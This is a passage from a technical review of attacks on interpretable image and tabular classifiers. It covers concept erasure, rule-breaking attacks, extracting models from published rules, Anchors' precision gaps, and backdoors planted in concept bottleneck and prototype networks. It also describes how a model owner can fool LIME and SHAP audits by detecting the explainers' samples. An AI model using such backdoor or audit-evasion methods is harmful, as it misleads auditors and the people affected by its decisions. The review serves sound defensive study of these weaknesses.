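| Ordinary attack that ignores concepts, joint training | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure, joint training | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Erasure, sequential training | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Erasure, adversarial training | 18 | 23 | 1 |

In joint training, the model learns concepts and classes together, while in sequential training it learns the concepts first and then keeps them fixed. Sinha and colleagues think joint training makes concepts easier to attack because it lets them pick up accidental correlations with the classes. Their erasure results fit this, but the confounding attack on the X-rays moved concept values more after sequential training (1.06 on average) than after joint training (0.57).

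The budget for birds was 0.2, but the erasure attack could change a pixel by at most 0.1 because it took 1,000 steps of 0.0001. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which may or may not be visible.

Introduction was less effective on birds, where it added about a third as many concepts as the picture originally had, and 92% of the original ones remained. On digits, it added 114% as many, but a digit has only two or three concepts. The reported measure for confounding is the Jaccard similarity of the concept sets before and after the attack, which is the number of concepts in both sets divided by the number in either. In the stop-sign example, the sets share "red" and "lettered" out of four concepts, which gives 0.5. For jointly trained models, the similarity was 0.38 on digits and 0.20 on birds.

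The adversarial training in the last row of the table adds attacked pictures to the training data. It helped a great deal with erasure, but the error rate on bird species rose from 19% to 28%.

Nobody extracted rules from these models, so the removal rates don't translate directly into rates of unfaithful rules. A successful erasure breaks a two-way rule (↔) whose antecedent includes the erased concept, while a one-way rule (→) with the same antecedent no longer applies to the input. Introducing a concept tends to break the rules of other classes. In the example, red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign still holds after the triangle is added, but red ∧ triangular → yield sign now applies to an image that the model classifies as a stop sign. I suspect the concepts easiest to erase are those the class depends on least, and a short rule would probably omit them.

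Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks*, scored how well the outputs of bird classifiers satisfied a list of given rules. At the largest attack budget they tested, the score of a LEN fell from 96.4 to 40.4, while its accuracy on species fell only from 62.4% to 59.4%.

### Changing the class through the concept scores

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (May 2026), Sridhar attacks the same layer with the opposite goal, to change the class while moving the concept scores as little as possible. The study uses photographs of 15 of the 200 species in the standard bird collection, each labelled with 312 visual attributes. An image network scores these 312 concepts, and a linear last step turns the scores into a class.

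Because the last step is linear, a formula gives the attack directly. Let c be the list of concept scores, w_k the weights for class k and b_k its constant. If the model currently prefers class y to a target class t by the margin

m = (w_y − w_t) · c + b_y − b_t,

then the shortest change that brings the two classes level is

δ = m (w_t − w_y) / ‖w_t − w_y‖²,

and its length is m / ‖w_t − w_y‖. Any slightly larger step in the same direction makes the model abandon class y.

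Suppose the score for "stop sign" is 3 × octagonal and the score for "yield sign" is 4 × triangular. A stop sign with 0.90 for octagonal and 0.10 for triangular scores 2.7 against 0.4, a margin of 2.3. The weights differ by (−3, 4), which has length 5, so the smallest change to the concept values that closes the margin has length 2.3 / 5 = 0.46. It lowers octagonal to 0.624 and raises triangular to 0.468, so both classes score 1.872. Any further change in the same direction makes the model predict "yield sign". Neither concept has crossed 0.5, so octagonal still counts as present and triangular as absent. The rule octagonal ∧ ¬triangular → stop sign therefore still gives "stop sign", which no longer matches the model's prediction.

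The undefended model in Sridhar's experiments also needed an average change of 0.46. Spread evenly over 312 concepts, that would be less than 0.03 each, so few concepts would have to cross the cut-off. Erasure moves a concept across the cut-off without changing the class. A rule that rounds the scores can therefore stop matching the classifier under either attack.

Sridhar reports "attackability", which is roughly one divided by the length of the shortest change that alters the class, and gives no table of success rates. Success rates would not mean much for this attack, since the formula always finds a set of scores that changes the class, provided the scores stay between 0 and 1. The undefended model's attackability was 2.196, although the paper gives 3.8 in other passages.

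The larger gap is that the abstract describes changes to input pixels, but the formula changes the concept scores, which an outside attacker can't normally reach. Sridhar connects the two by assuming that the detectors stretch distances by at most a factor L, so that a change of length d in the scores requires a change of at least d / L in the picture. This bound doesn't guarantee that a picture with the desired scores exists, let alone one that looks like the original. Sridhar also claims that making attacks harder in the scores always makes them harder in the pixels, but this doesn't follow. If the detectors respond ten times more strongly to one kind of change than to another, a larger change in the scores can require a smaller change in the picture. The evidence for pixel attacks is two albatross photographs that the undefended model misclassified, one altered by projected gradient descent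 and the other by noise.

The proposed defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training objective that rewards increasing the smallest change an attack requires. According to the abstract, it raises the required change from 0.46 to more than 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2%, but in the results table these two figures come from different settings. The setting that raised the required change to 4,249.58 reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 61.6%, and the setting that lowered accuracy by only two points raised the required change to 14.30.

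The figure of 4,249.58 is also impossible if it measures what its definition describes. Two lists of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most √312 ≈ 17.7 apart, so replacing one bird's scores with those of a bird the model assigns to another species always changes the class within that distance. I would treat the 0.46 as a plausible measurement and disregard the larger numbers.

### Is the bottleneck a liability?

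Sridhar makes a broader claim in the study's title, that interpretability itself can become a liability. Sridhar argues that a bottleneck narrows the attacker's task to manipulating a few hundred named quantities. Someone who knows dermatology can guess that suppressing "irregular border" will make a malignant mole look benign to the model, and the resulting diagnosis will seem plausible to a doctor. The worry is reasonable, but the experiments include no classifier without a bottleneck, so they can't show that the bottleneck made anything worse.

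In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran that comparison in September 2026. They tested a standard image network and a bottleneck model built on the same network, both on artificial pictures. Using an image generator, they could change a picture either by adding noise to the generator's internal code, which alters the picture gradually, or by flipping concepts such as wing colour before the generator drew the bird.

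The bottleneck made little difference when the changes were random. Flipping five of 15 concepts changed the predicted species in 77.7% of cases for the standard network and 80.1% for the bottleneck model, the only difference on birds that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the researchers instead searched for the most damaging changes, the bottleneck model was harder to fool through the generator's code but easier to fool through the concepts. This partly supports the charge that the bottleneck is a liability, but only for attacks through the concepts.

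This experiment provides limited evidence about faithfulness. Flipping a concept changes the bird in the picture, so a new prediction may be correct. Zhang and colleagues also measured only whether the class changed, and didn't check any rule against it. They found, however, that class changes were more closely related to how far the bottleneck's scores had moved than to how many concepts had flipped. That fits the yield-sign example, where the class changes before any concept does.

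### Prototype networks and a different attacker

Some researchers regard labelled concepts as a source of security. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) compares concept bottleneck models with prototype networks, which classify a picture by matching its parts to stored examples. A prototype network might explain "this is a least auklet" by showing that the eye resembles the eye in a stored photograph of another auklet. The stored examples have no names, so a person has to judge how the parts are alike.

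Baniecki and Biecek exploited this by replacing the stored bird parts with car parts and retraining the final layer. The accuracy of the best of their three bird classifiers fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. Another classifier recognised a least auklet mainly by the resemblance between its eye and a car headlight. They also planted backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a model, in networks for skin lesions and bone X-rays. A small patch in the corner of the picture triggered the backdoor and changed the predicted class in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the network and the version of the attack. In one version the training aimed to keep the explanation unchanged, and in the other the explanation gave false evidence for the new class.

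They argue that bottleneck models would resist both attacks better, but they didn't test one. These models have no stored examples to swap, and a person can compare a label such as "irregular border" with the picture, which should make a backdoor easier to notice.

The attacker in this argument has access to the model or its training. Sinha and colleagues instead leave the model alone and alter the picture, while Sridhar alters the scores that a fixed model has computed. Baniecki and Biecek mention the earlier attacks on pictures but choose to study backdoors. The two positions are compatible because labels can make it hard to change what "octagonal" means and still not prevent a few altered pixels from switching it off.

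The advantage of labels is uncertain even against an attacker who can interfere with training. *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built a backdoor in a concept bottleneck model, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposed a defence. Both came before Baniecki and Biecek wrote that there was no work on such backdoors. Lai and colleagues altered 20 of the 116 concept labels on some of the training images and relabelled the birds in them as a chosen species. With 2% of the training data altered, the stronger version of the attack made the model classify 77.7% of birds with the trigger concepts as that species, while accuracy on normal birds fell only from 80.7% to 80.3%. With 10% altered, the attack's success rate was 93.0% and accuracy fell to 75.5%.

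The named concepts didn't help people spot the trigger. Three computer-vision experts examined the concept values of 60 samples, half of them tampered with, and had F1 scores of 0.674, 0.340 and 0.061. Calling every sample tampered would have scored 0.667. A rule extracted from clean pictures would probably miss the trigger as well, because none of those pictures would have its combination of 20 concept values.

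In these tests, the researchers wrote the trigger directly into the concept scores. A real attacker would need a picture that makes the detectors produce all 20 values, and Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this step. A modified confounding attack might produce such a picture, since confounding attacks change pixels to set chosen concepts.

It is still unclear whether labelled concepts are also more robust than prototypes against an attacker who only alters pictures. Baniecki and Biecek cite work from 2021 in which a simple adversarial example broke a prototype network. Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype network as well as their bottleneck model, but they used a different set of pictures and a different number of concepts, and they warn against comparing the certified results directly.

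## Attacks that aim to make a stated rule false

The rule red ∧ octagonal → stop sign may still hold after an attack that only erases "octagonal" or only changes the class. To break the rule, an attacker has to remove the class while keeping both concepts. Dankworth and colleagues sketched such an attack in a position paper in October 2025. In 2026, Dankworth and a larger team tested it on pictures and program code, calling it a concept-based property attack. The attacker adds linear concept detectors to a trained network and turns the rule into a score between 0 and 1. An ordinary attack method then searches within the perturbation budget for a change that pushes the score towards zero.

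Each part of such an attack has precedents. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) describes searching for sentences that make a language model break a given rule, such as "if one sentence contradicts another, the second contradicts the first". *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic* (2022) attached concept detectors to a trained network and scored its outputs against rules, but for debugging and monitoring rather than for attacks. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes training methods that use projected gradient descent to find constraint-violating inputs near a training example, and then train the network on those inputs.

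### Turning a rule into a score

A rule that is only true or false, like a count of flipped concepts, gives a gradient-based attack no useful gradient. Fuzzy logic avoids this problem by letting statements be partly true, with values between 0 and 1. In the Gödel version, which Dankworth and colleagues use for pictures, "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" takes the smaller of the two values and "a or b" takes the larger. Since "a implies b" means the same as "not a, or b", its value is max(1 − a, b).

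| Rule | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Score of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red ∧ octagonal → stop sign, clean | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | max(1 − 0.80, 0.95) = 0.95 |
| red ∧ octagonal → stop sign, attacked | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.20 | max(1 − 0.75, 0.20) = 0.25 |
| ¬octagonal → ¬stop sign, clean | – | 0.80 | 0.95 | max(0.80, 0.05) = 0.80 |
| ¬octagonal → ¬stop sign, attacked | – | 0.10 | 0.90 | max(0.10, 0.10) = 0.10 |

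In the first pair of rows, the detectors still detect a red octagon after the attack, but the network no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. The class score of 0.95 determines the rule's score on the clean picture, so the attack starts by lowering only the class score. Once that reaches 0.20, the larger term is 1 − 0.75, where 0.75 is the score for octagon, the weaker concept. The attack then tries to raise the octagon score.

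In the second pair, the rule's score simplifies to max(octagonal, 1 − stop sign). On the clean picture, the octagon score is the larger term, so the attack targets that detector. The rule fails, but the class never changes. Erasing the concept while holding the class fixed, as in the previous section, would have the same result.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, worked out these slopes for networks that learn to obey rules, and an attack follows the same slopes downhill. They call max(1 − a, b) the Kleene-Dienes implication, because Gödel logic has a different implication, which equals 1 if a ≤ b and b otherwise. The Gödel implication would be nearly useless here, because the clean stop sign would score 1 and stay at 1 while the class fell from 0.95 to 0.90, so the attack would have no slope to follow. It also did badly in training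 on handwritten digits, where it gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 95.0% without rules and 96.1% with max(1 − a, b).

If concept values are rounded at a cut-off of 0.5, the Gödel score falls below 0.5 exactly when the rule is false for the rounded values. This does not hold for other fuzzy logics. Product logic, for instance, multiplies the values, so if "red" and "octagonal" each score 0.7, "red and octagonal" scores 0.49 and counts as false even though each concept counts as present. According to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), earlier work proved that no differentiable logic of this kind can have every desirable property.

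Even the Gödel score can differ from the network's decision. A network with dozens of classes may output "stop sign" with a score of only 0.4 because every other class scores lower. The fuzzy rule then treats the class as absent, although the network outputs it. Anyone using the attack to test faithfulness should check the final decision as well as the score.

### What the theorem covers

Ordinary attacks are a special case of this one. An attacker who wants any wrong class for a stop sign is attacking the rule "true → stop sign", whose antecedent always holds. An attacker who wants the network to output "speed limit" is attacking "true → ¬speed limit". Replacing "true" with "red ∧ octagonal" adds a requirement, since the attacked picture must now also keep both concepts. Dankworth and colleagues prove that the outputs that count as success for the rule attack are therefore a subset of those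 for the ordinary attack, or the same set. (Read literally, the set of class outputs does not shrink at all if some concept scores satisfy the antecedent. The set of successful pairs, each made up of a class output and a list of concept scores, is what shrinks.)

They describe this as a reduced search space, but the attacker searches the same pictures within the same budget, and fewer of them count as a success. Every picture that breaks red ∧ octagonal → stop sign also removes the class, so the smallest change that breaks the rule is at least as large as the smallest change that removes the class.

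The theorem has little bearing on the rule ¬octagonal → ¬stop sign. An ordinary attack on a picture of a stop sign succeeds when the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign", but breaking this rule requires that it still does, so no output can achieve both. The theorem instead compares an attack on the rule with a targeted attack towards "stop sign", which has already succeeded on any correctly classified stop sign. The theorem also covers only a single rule. An attacker facing a list of rules needs to break only one of them, so each added rule can give the attacker another way to succeed.

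An ordinary attack might suppress the "red" concept and, with it, the class prediction, which leaves the rule true. In their position paper, Dankworth and colleagues guessed that this would be easier than making the rule false, because concept detectors are noisy.

### The picture experiments

Dankworth and colleagues trained five architectures (LeNet-5, M3, ResNet-8, VGG-16 and a vision transformer) on each of three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and a biased version of the traffic signs. In the biased version, each class had its own coloured 5×5-pixel square pasted onto the left of the image, so a network can learn to classify the images by the square instead of the sign. They chose a budget of ε = 0.3 after trying several values on the digits, then used the same budget for the signs.

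To train the sign detectors, they generated pictures that combined shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. On real signs only a stop sign is octagonal, so a detector trained on those could use the lettering as a cue for the shape. The resulting shape and colour detectors were nearly perfect on clean pictures, with F1 scores above 0.96. The detector for the word "STOP" ranged from 0.904 in VGG-16 down to 0.196 in the vision transformer. That is a problem, because the stop-sign rule they attacked was

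stop sign ↔ octagonal ∧ red ∧ stop lettering.

In the vision transformer, this rule can fail because the detector can't read, whatever the network itself has learned.

Some of the rules also conflict with each other. Under one rule, a sign is "no entry" if and only if it is circular and white with a red border. Under another, a 30 km/h sign has the same shape and colours plus the number 30. A correctly classified 30 km/h sign therefore breaks the "no entry" rule even without an attack.

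The attack lowered the share of satisfied rules (a crude measure, as explained earlier) by very different amounts. On the unbiased signs, the share fell from 0.937 to 0.212 for LeNet-5 but only from 0.910 to 0.879 for VGG-16. In the small networks, the rule attack was less likely than an ordinary attack to change the class. It caused LeNet-5 to misclassify 69% of signs and 40% of digits, compared with 94% and 90% for the ordinary attack. On signs, both attacks had misclassification rates above 99% for the other architectures except M3. Because these rates don't count broken rules, they don't show whether breaking a rule is harder than changing the class.

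The attack was mainly meant for retraining. Dankworth and colleagues retrained each network on equal parts clean and attacked pictures, using three kinds of attack. One was ordinary projected gradient descent, one broke rules, and one pushed the network to satisfy more rules. The last served as a control, because if attacked pictures of any sort help equally, the logic contributes nothing. The table gives F1 scores on clean pictures for networks first trained on the biased signs.

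| Network | Before retraining | Ordinary attack | Rule-breaking attack | Rule-satisfying attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

The clean test pictures presumably had no rectangles, since a network that relied on rectangles could hardly have scored as low as 0.132 if they did. Rule-breaking examples did best or tied for best on every network, which fits the idea that they help remove the shortcut. But their advantage over ordinary examples is at most two points, and for ResNet-8 it is smaller than the spread between runs. Networks retrained with the control also recovered almost as much. If the clean half of the retraining data had no rectangles either, those pictures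 alone could explain most of the recovery, and the comparison includes no network retrained only on clean pictures to check this.

On the unbiased signs, the pattern was similar, and clean scores were within about two points of each other. Robustness to ordinary attacks improved greatly, but less than with ordinary adversarial training. LeNet-5's score rose from 0.057 to 0.822 with rule-breaking examples and to 0.906 with ordinary ones. For M3, the control (0.849) scored higher than the rule-breaking version (0.788), so the direction of the rule attack can't explain M3's robustness. On the digits, several VGG-16 runs failed to converge with either kind of rule attack.

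It is hard to tell whether the retrained networks follow the rules better, because the researchers kept the old detectors fixed during retraining and many of them stopped working. In VGG-16, the F1 score for "STOP" lettering on the unbiased signs fell from 0.904 to 0.018 after training on rule-breaking examples, and the score for "octagonal" fell from 1.0 to 0.635. Ordinary retraining caused similar drops. The position paper had warned of this problem and suggested retraining the detectors alongside the network.

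### The code experiment

The same method can search program code, where nobody can nudge a pixel. Dankworth and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, to say whether a function written in C contains a vulnerability. They attached detectors for five concepts, such as an unsafe memory operation or a bounds check. Their rule was

unsafe operation ∧ (risky size ∨ ¬bounds check ∨ unchecked return value ∨ unchecked allocation) → vulnerable.

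Dankworth and colleagues made adversarial examples by applying random chains of up to four edits that don't change what the program does, such as renaming a function or inserting dead code. For the standard attack they kept the versions that flipped the model's answer, and for the rule attack those that flipped the rule between true and false. On average, a run produced 27,032 versions that flipped the answer and 2,536 that flipped the rule, so random edits flipped the answer far more often, at least in this setting. They then cut both sets to the same size and fine-tuned the model further on each.

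| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.514 | 0.569 |
| After standard adversarial tuning | 0.589 | 0.683 | 0.407 | 0.423 |
| After rule-based tuning | 0.650 | 0.645 | 0.551 | 0.587 |

Standard tuning lowered the F1 score substantially on average, although the score varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.167. Rule-based tuning avoided that drop. It scored 0.018 higher than the baseline, but this gain is less than half the standard deviation of either score, so it may be noise. All three F1 scores are modest. The reported figures imply that about 47% of the test functions were vulnerable, so a program that labeled every function vulnerable would have an F1 score of about 0.64.

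### Attacking a rule extracted from the model

The researchers wrote these rules by hand, from what people know about digits, road signs and memory errors, so the rules are not explanations of a network. The attack tests whether a network's outputs conform to that knowledge. A network that relies on the coloured rectangles will probably violate the stop-sign rule. A rule extracted from the same network might be "yellow rectangle ↔ stop sign", which is absurd as a description of stop signs but could be faithful to the network under every attack within the budget.

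The search works just as well on an extracted rule. If it breaks the rule, the explanation has failed to describe the network on that input, whatever the picture shows, and the network's answer may even be right. This differs from breaking a wanted rule, where the fault may lie with the class, a detector or the rule itself, as with "no entry", and someone has to look at the picture to find out.

An attack on an extracted rule also tends to expose what the rule leaves out. In the earlier example, the explanation of a Logic Explained Network was octagonal ↔ stop sign, although the network still used "red". An attacker who tries to lower the stop-sign score while keeping the octagon score high has little choice but to change the redness, and a slight tint is enough. In a concept bottleneck model, such an attack can exploit only omitted concepts and rounding.

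The right repair also depends on whether people want the network to obey the rule. If they do, retraining the network makes sense, but retraining it to obey its own explanation could entrench a bias. For example, if an animal classifier's explanation is snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf, the attacked pictures that break this rule may include wolves without snow that the network classified correctly. It would be better to correct the rule, if the available concepts allow it.

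Failing to find an input that makes an extracted rule false is weak evidence that the rule is safe. Gradient attacks can get stuck, and this may be more likely when the slope of the score keeps switching from one condition to another.

### What a published rule tells an attacker

If a model consists of rules, an attacker can't make those rules unfaithful, but publishing them helps the attacker in another way. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) consider a lender whose model refuses any application that matches at least one rule in a secret set. The lender has to explain each refusal, and the obvious explanation is the rule that matched.

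Suppose the explanation is "income up to $5,000 → refuse". The attacker knows the decision for everyone below that threshold without asking again. The attacker then resubmits the same application with an income of $5,001. If the lender approves it, the attacker has found a one-dollar change that flips the decision. If not, another rule must apply, and the lender has to disclose that one too. Zhong and colleagues also let the attacker count how often each feature appears in the explanations and try the most frequent ones first.

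The attacker can then build a copy of the lender's model. The copy refuses anyone who matches a disclosed rule and uses an ordinary classifier, trained on the lender's answers so far, for everyone else. Because the rules are exact, they never make the copy refuse anyone the lender would approve. The attacker can study the copy offline, without sending the lender suspicious queries.

Their defence, Faithful Defense, adds a few conditions to the explanation that the applicant also meets, chosen so that it covers as few people in the training data as possible. If the real rule is "income < $5,000", the lender might tell a 19-year-old "income < $5,000 and age ≤ 20". An explanation is faithful if it contains all the conditions of some rule that the applicant matches, so this one is still faithful, and the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. An attacker who changes only the age to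 21 and resubmits wastes a query on another refusal.

In tests on three credit datasets, with up to 2,000 queries, the padded rules revealed the decision for fewer refused applicants than the original rules did. On the two larger datasets, the attacker's copy was also usually less accurate, and sometimes hardly better than a copy made without explanations. The difference was less clear on the smallest dataset, which has 480 applications.

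Padding can mislead honest applicants. The 19-year-old may conclude that waiting two years would help, when age has nothing to do with the refusal. Zhong and colleagues argue that the law requires lenders to give reasons but not advice on how to get approved, and that such advice would reveal which features the model uses.

Faithful explanations can leak information about a model, as a comparison with LIME shows. LIME is a popular method that explains a decision with a simple local approximation. When Zhong and colleagues treated LIME's explanations as rules, these wrongly predicted refusal for 19.8% of the people approved in the largest dataset, while the padded rules never did. Yet in some tests the padded rules protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 queries, because an attacker can put true rules directly into a copy of the model.

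Other kinds of explanation vary in how much they help an attacker. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) reports that using explanations to choose which features to alter lowered the attacked models' accuracy by a further 13.4% on average. But when Magara, Zhang and colleagues tried to copy models of tabular data in *CUTPURSE* (2026), rankings of important features from LIME and a similar method, SHAP, gave no systematic advantage. LIME also reports numerical ranges for features, and these improved the copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. By default, the ends of those ranges are quartiles of background data, whereas the $5,000 threshold in a faithful rule comes from the model. Attackers did about as well with ranges computed from their own data.

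*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) reconstructs decision trees and forests exactly from counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would get a different decision. The algorithm submits the centre of a region, say (0.5, 0.5). If the nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature, so the algorithm splits the region there and repeats the process in each part. If a region has no counterfactual, all of it belongs to one class. The attack needs a service that will search for counterfactuals inside any region the attacker names, and Magara and colleagues say real services rarely offer this.

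A published rule about pictures is less useful to an attacker than one about loans. The loan rule contains a number that the attacker can type into a form. The rule red ∧ octagonal ↔ stop sign shows which concepts to suppress, but the attacker still has to find pixel changes that alter the detectors' outputs.

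## Rules fitted from samples: Anchors and surrogate rule sets

A lender whose model consists of rules can give exact reasons for refusing a loan. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers has to infer a rule from a sample of those answers, and that rule may fail on inputs the sample did not cover.

### How Anchors finds a rule

Anchors, the method by Ribeiro and colleagues that produced the FICO rule quoted earlier, explains one decision at a time. It looks for a few conditions that nearly guarantee the model's answer, whatever happens to the rest of the input. Let f be the model, x the input to explain and A a set of conditions that x meets. Anchors estimates the precision

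prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where z is a randomly altered copy of x that still meets A. The conditions count as an anchor if their precision is at least a threshold τ, usually 0.95.

The search begins with single conditions, such as "the sign is red". For each candidate, Anchors generates altered copies of x that keep the condition, runs the model on them and records how often the class stays the same. It keeps the most promising candidates, adds another condition to each and repeats until one passes the threshold. Because queries take time, Anchors treats the choice among candidates as a multi-armed bandit problem and spends most of its queries on those whose ranking is still in doubt. It guarantees that, with high probability, the true precision of the resulting rule is at least τ.

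In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) describe a restaurant review that praises the menu and the food, then calls the service "not bad" and the prices "fine". A model classifies the review as positive, and the anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". The anchor has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

The coverage means that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words, but the 97% precision was measured on altered copies of this one review. Neither number measures how often the model classifies the other matching reviews as positive. A mostly negative review can also contain all four words, for example "The food was not great and the service was bad, but the wine was fine."

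### What the other 5% leaves open

Suppose a sign classifier takes 22 yes-or-no concepts, and Anchors explains one decision with the rule red ∧ octagonal → stop sign. The other 20 concepts can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If all of these are equally likely among the altered copies, the rule can have 95% precision even though the classifier assigns about 52,000 of the combinations to another class. The rule would fail on about one in twenty random copies, but an attacker who finds one failing combination and can produce it can make the rule fail every time.

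Even if the model classifies all 1,000 sampled copies as "stop sign", the usual 95% confidence bound allows an exception rate of up to 0.3%, or about 3,100 combinations.

The attacker can also use inputs that the sampler would never produce. For text, Lopardo and colleagues show that the default version of Anchors in effect makes copies of the original in which each word outside the anchor has an independent 50% chance of being replaced with the token "UNK" (for "unknown"). In a 100-word review with a four-word anchor, an average copy loses 48 words, and the chance that exactly one word changes is about 1 in 10²⁷. But an attacker would usually change only one or two words, because a reader is unlikely to notice. The default sampler also never adds a word or swaps in a real one. A rule can therefore have a precision of 100% and still fail on the texts most similar to the original.

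The original description of Anchors proposed replacing words with similar words that are the same part of speech, which would produce more natural texts. Lopardo and colleagues note that the official software doesn't offer this, although users can have a language model choose the replacements.

### Counting the exceptions

In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) estimated the precision of Anchors rules from the model itself instead of from samples, which is possible for some small models.

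They used binarized neural networks, in which every weight and activation is either 1 or −1. A neuron in such a network outputs 1 if a sum of its inputs, each multiplied by 1 or −1, reaches a threshold. That sum is a whole number, so they could round the threshold up to a whole number as well. Each neuron then becomes a logical statement of the form "at least k of these conditions are true", and the whole network becomes one long formula. They joined it to two more formulas, one for the anchor and one for the inputs they wanted to allow. The precision is then

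(number of solutions in which the network gives the predicted class) / (number of all solutions).

Counting solutions exactly was not feasible even for networks with about 25 neurons per layer. The formula for one of them had 75,000 variables and 290,000 clauses. The researchers therefore used ApproxMC3, a program that estimates the number of solutions using a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true. Their settings guarantee only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number, with a probability of at least 80%. In practice the program is much more accurate, with an error of about 4% in earlier tests.

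The classifiers predicted whether a person in census records earns more than $50,000, whether a person released from prison in North Carolina will reoffend, and whether an applicant on the Lending Club website will get a loan. For each dataset, Narodytska and colleagues ran Anchors on 300 randomly chosen inputs with the threshold at 0.95. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The table shows the average gap between the reported precision and the counted precision.

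| Data | Gap over all inputs that match the rule | Gap over matching inputs near the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Census income | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Reoffending | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Loans | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The errors were mostly overestimates of precision, so a gap of 0.34 puts the counted precision at around 0.65. On the census data, roughly one in three inputs that matched a typical rule got the other class, although Anchors had reported about one in a hundred. "Near the original" is a loose description, because these inputs could differ in up to half of the features that the rule left open. Far more combinations change close to half of those features than change only one or two, so the right-hand column gives little information about small edits.

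The count also gives every permitted combination equal weight, including absurd ones, such as a husband who has never married. Anchors may have estimated the precision accurately on its own samples. If so, the gap shows how much a rule's precision depends on who chooses the inputs, which an attacker can exploit. The 0.35 does not measure an attacker's chance of success, because a lender may reject a contradictory application before it reaches the model, and an attacker who can search will do much better than a random draw.

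The same formulas could help that search. If the researchers had also required the network to give the other class, a SAT solver could have returned a specific input that breaks the rule. Explainers that use proof instead of sampling establish a rule by showing that no such input exists.

### What the theory says about text

Lopardo and colleagues present the first theoretical analysis of Anchors. They study an idealised version that checks every possible set of words and picks the shortest one with a precision of at least 0.95, breaking ties by highest precision. The standard software gave very similar results in their experiments. They assume that the classifier uses TF-IDF, a common representation that gives a word more weight if it is frequent in the text and rare in other texts.

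Some results are reassuring. If a classifier ignores a word, that word doesn't appear in the anchor. For a linear classifier, which adds up a score for each word, the anchor consists of the words with the highest scores for the predicted class, after an adjustment for rarity. In experiments with neural networks, the anchor similarly tended to contain the words for which a small increase in weight would raise the model's score the most.

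But Anchors can leave out a word that the model depends on if the text repeats it often enough. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "fresh" and "tasty", and one review uses "fresh" once and "tasty" five times. In copies that keep "fresh", the coin flips remove all five uses of "tasty" only 1 time in 32. The rule fresh → positive therefore has a precision of 96.9%, which passes the threshold. The full rule, fresh ∧ tasty → positive, has a precision of 100%, but Anchors picks the first rule because it is shorter. An attacker can then replace every "tasty" with "delicious". The review means the same to a reader and still contains "fresh", but the classifier labels it negative.

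Another theorem shows that Anchors will choose the same words when its precision estimates are slightly wrong, as long as the threshold allows for the error. With the usual tolerance of 0.05, the best anchor must have a precision of at least 0.9875, competing anchors of the same length must have at most 0.9625, and every estimate must be within 0.0125 of the true value. This stability under sampling noise doesn't imply that the rule holds for a review that someone has edited, or that Anchors would choose the same words for it.

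### Models that recognise the explainer's samples

The attacker can also be the model's owner, for example a company that wants to pass an audit. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how such an owner can exploit the difference between real inputs and an explainer's samples.

Their model has three parts. The first is a biased classifier f, which might decide on the basis of race. The second is a harmless classifier ψ, which uses some irrelevant feature. The third is a detector that judges whether an input is real. To train the detector, the owner generates altered records in the way the explainer would and mixes them with real ones. The complete model gives

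f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks like an explainer's sample.

The detector can work because an explainer that changes features at random creates unlikely records, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model then makes biased decisions about real people but harmless ones on most of the explainer's samples. The explanation may describe the model correctly on those samples and still be wrong about nearly every real person, even when nobody has altered a real input.

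Slack and colleagues' attack is clearly relevant to Anchors, which they name among the explainers that rely on altered inputs, but they tested it only on the feature-scoring methods LIME and SHAP. The later defences in Carmichael and Scheirer's *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023) and in *SHLIME* (2025) concern the same two methods. Carmichael and Scheirer look for model outputs that are unusual given their inputs, which can reveal that a model treats the explainer's samples differently from real data.

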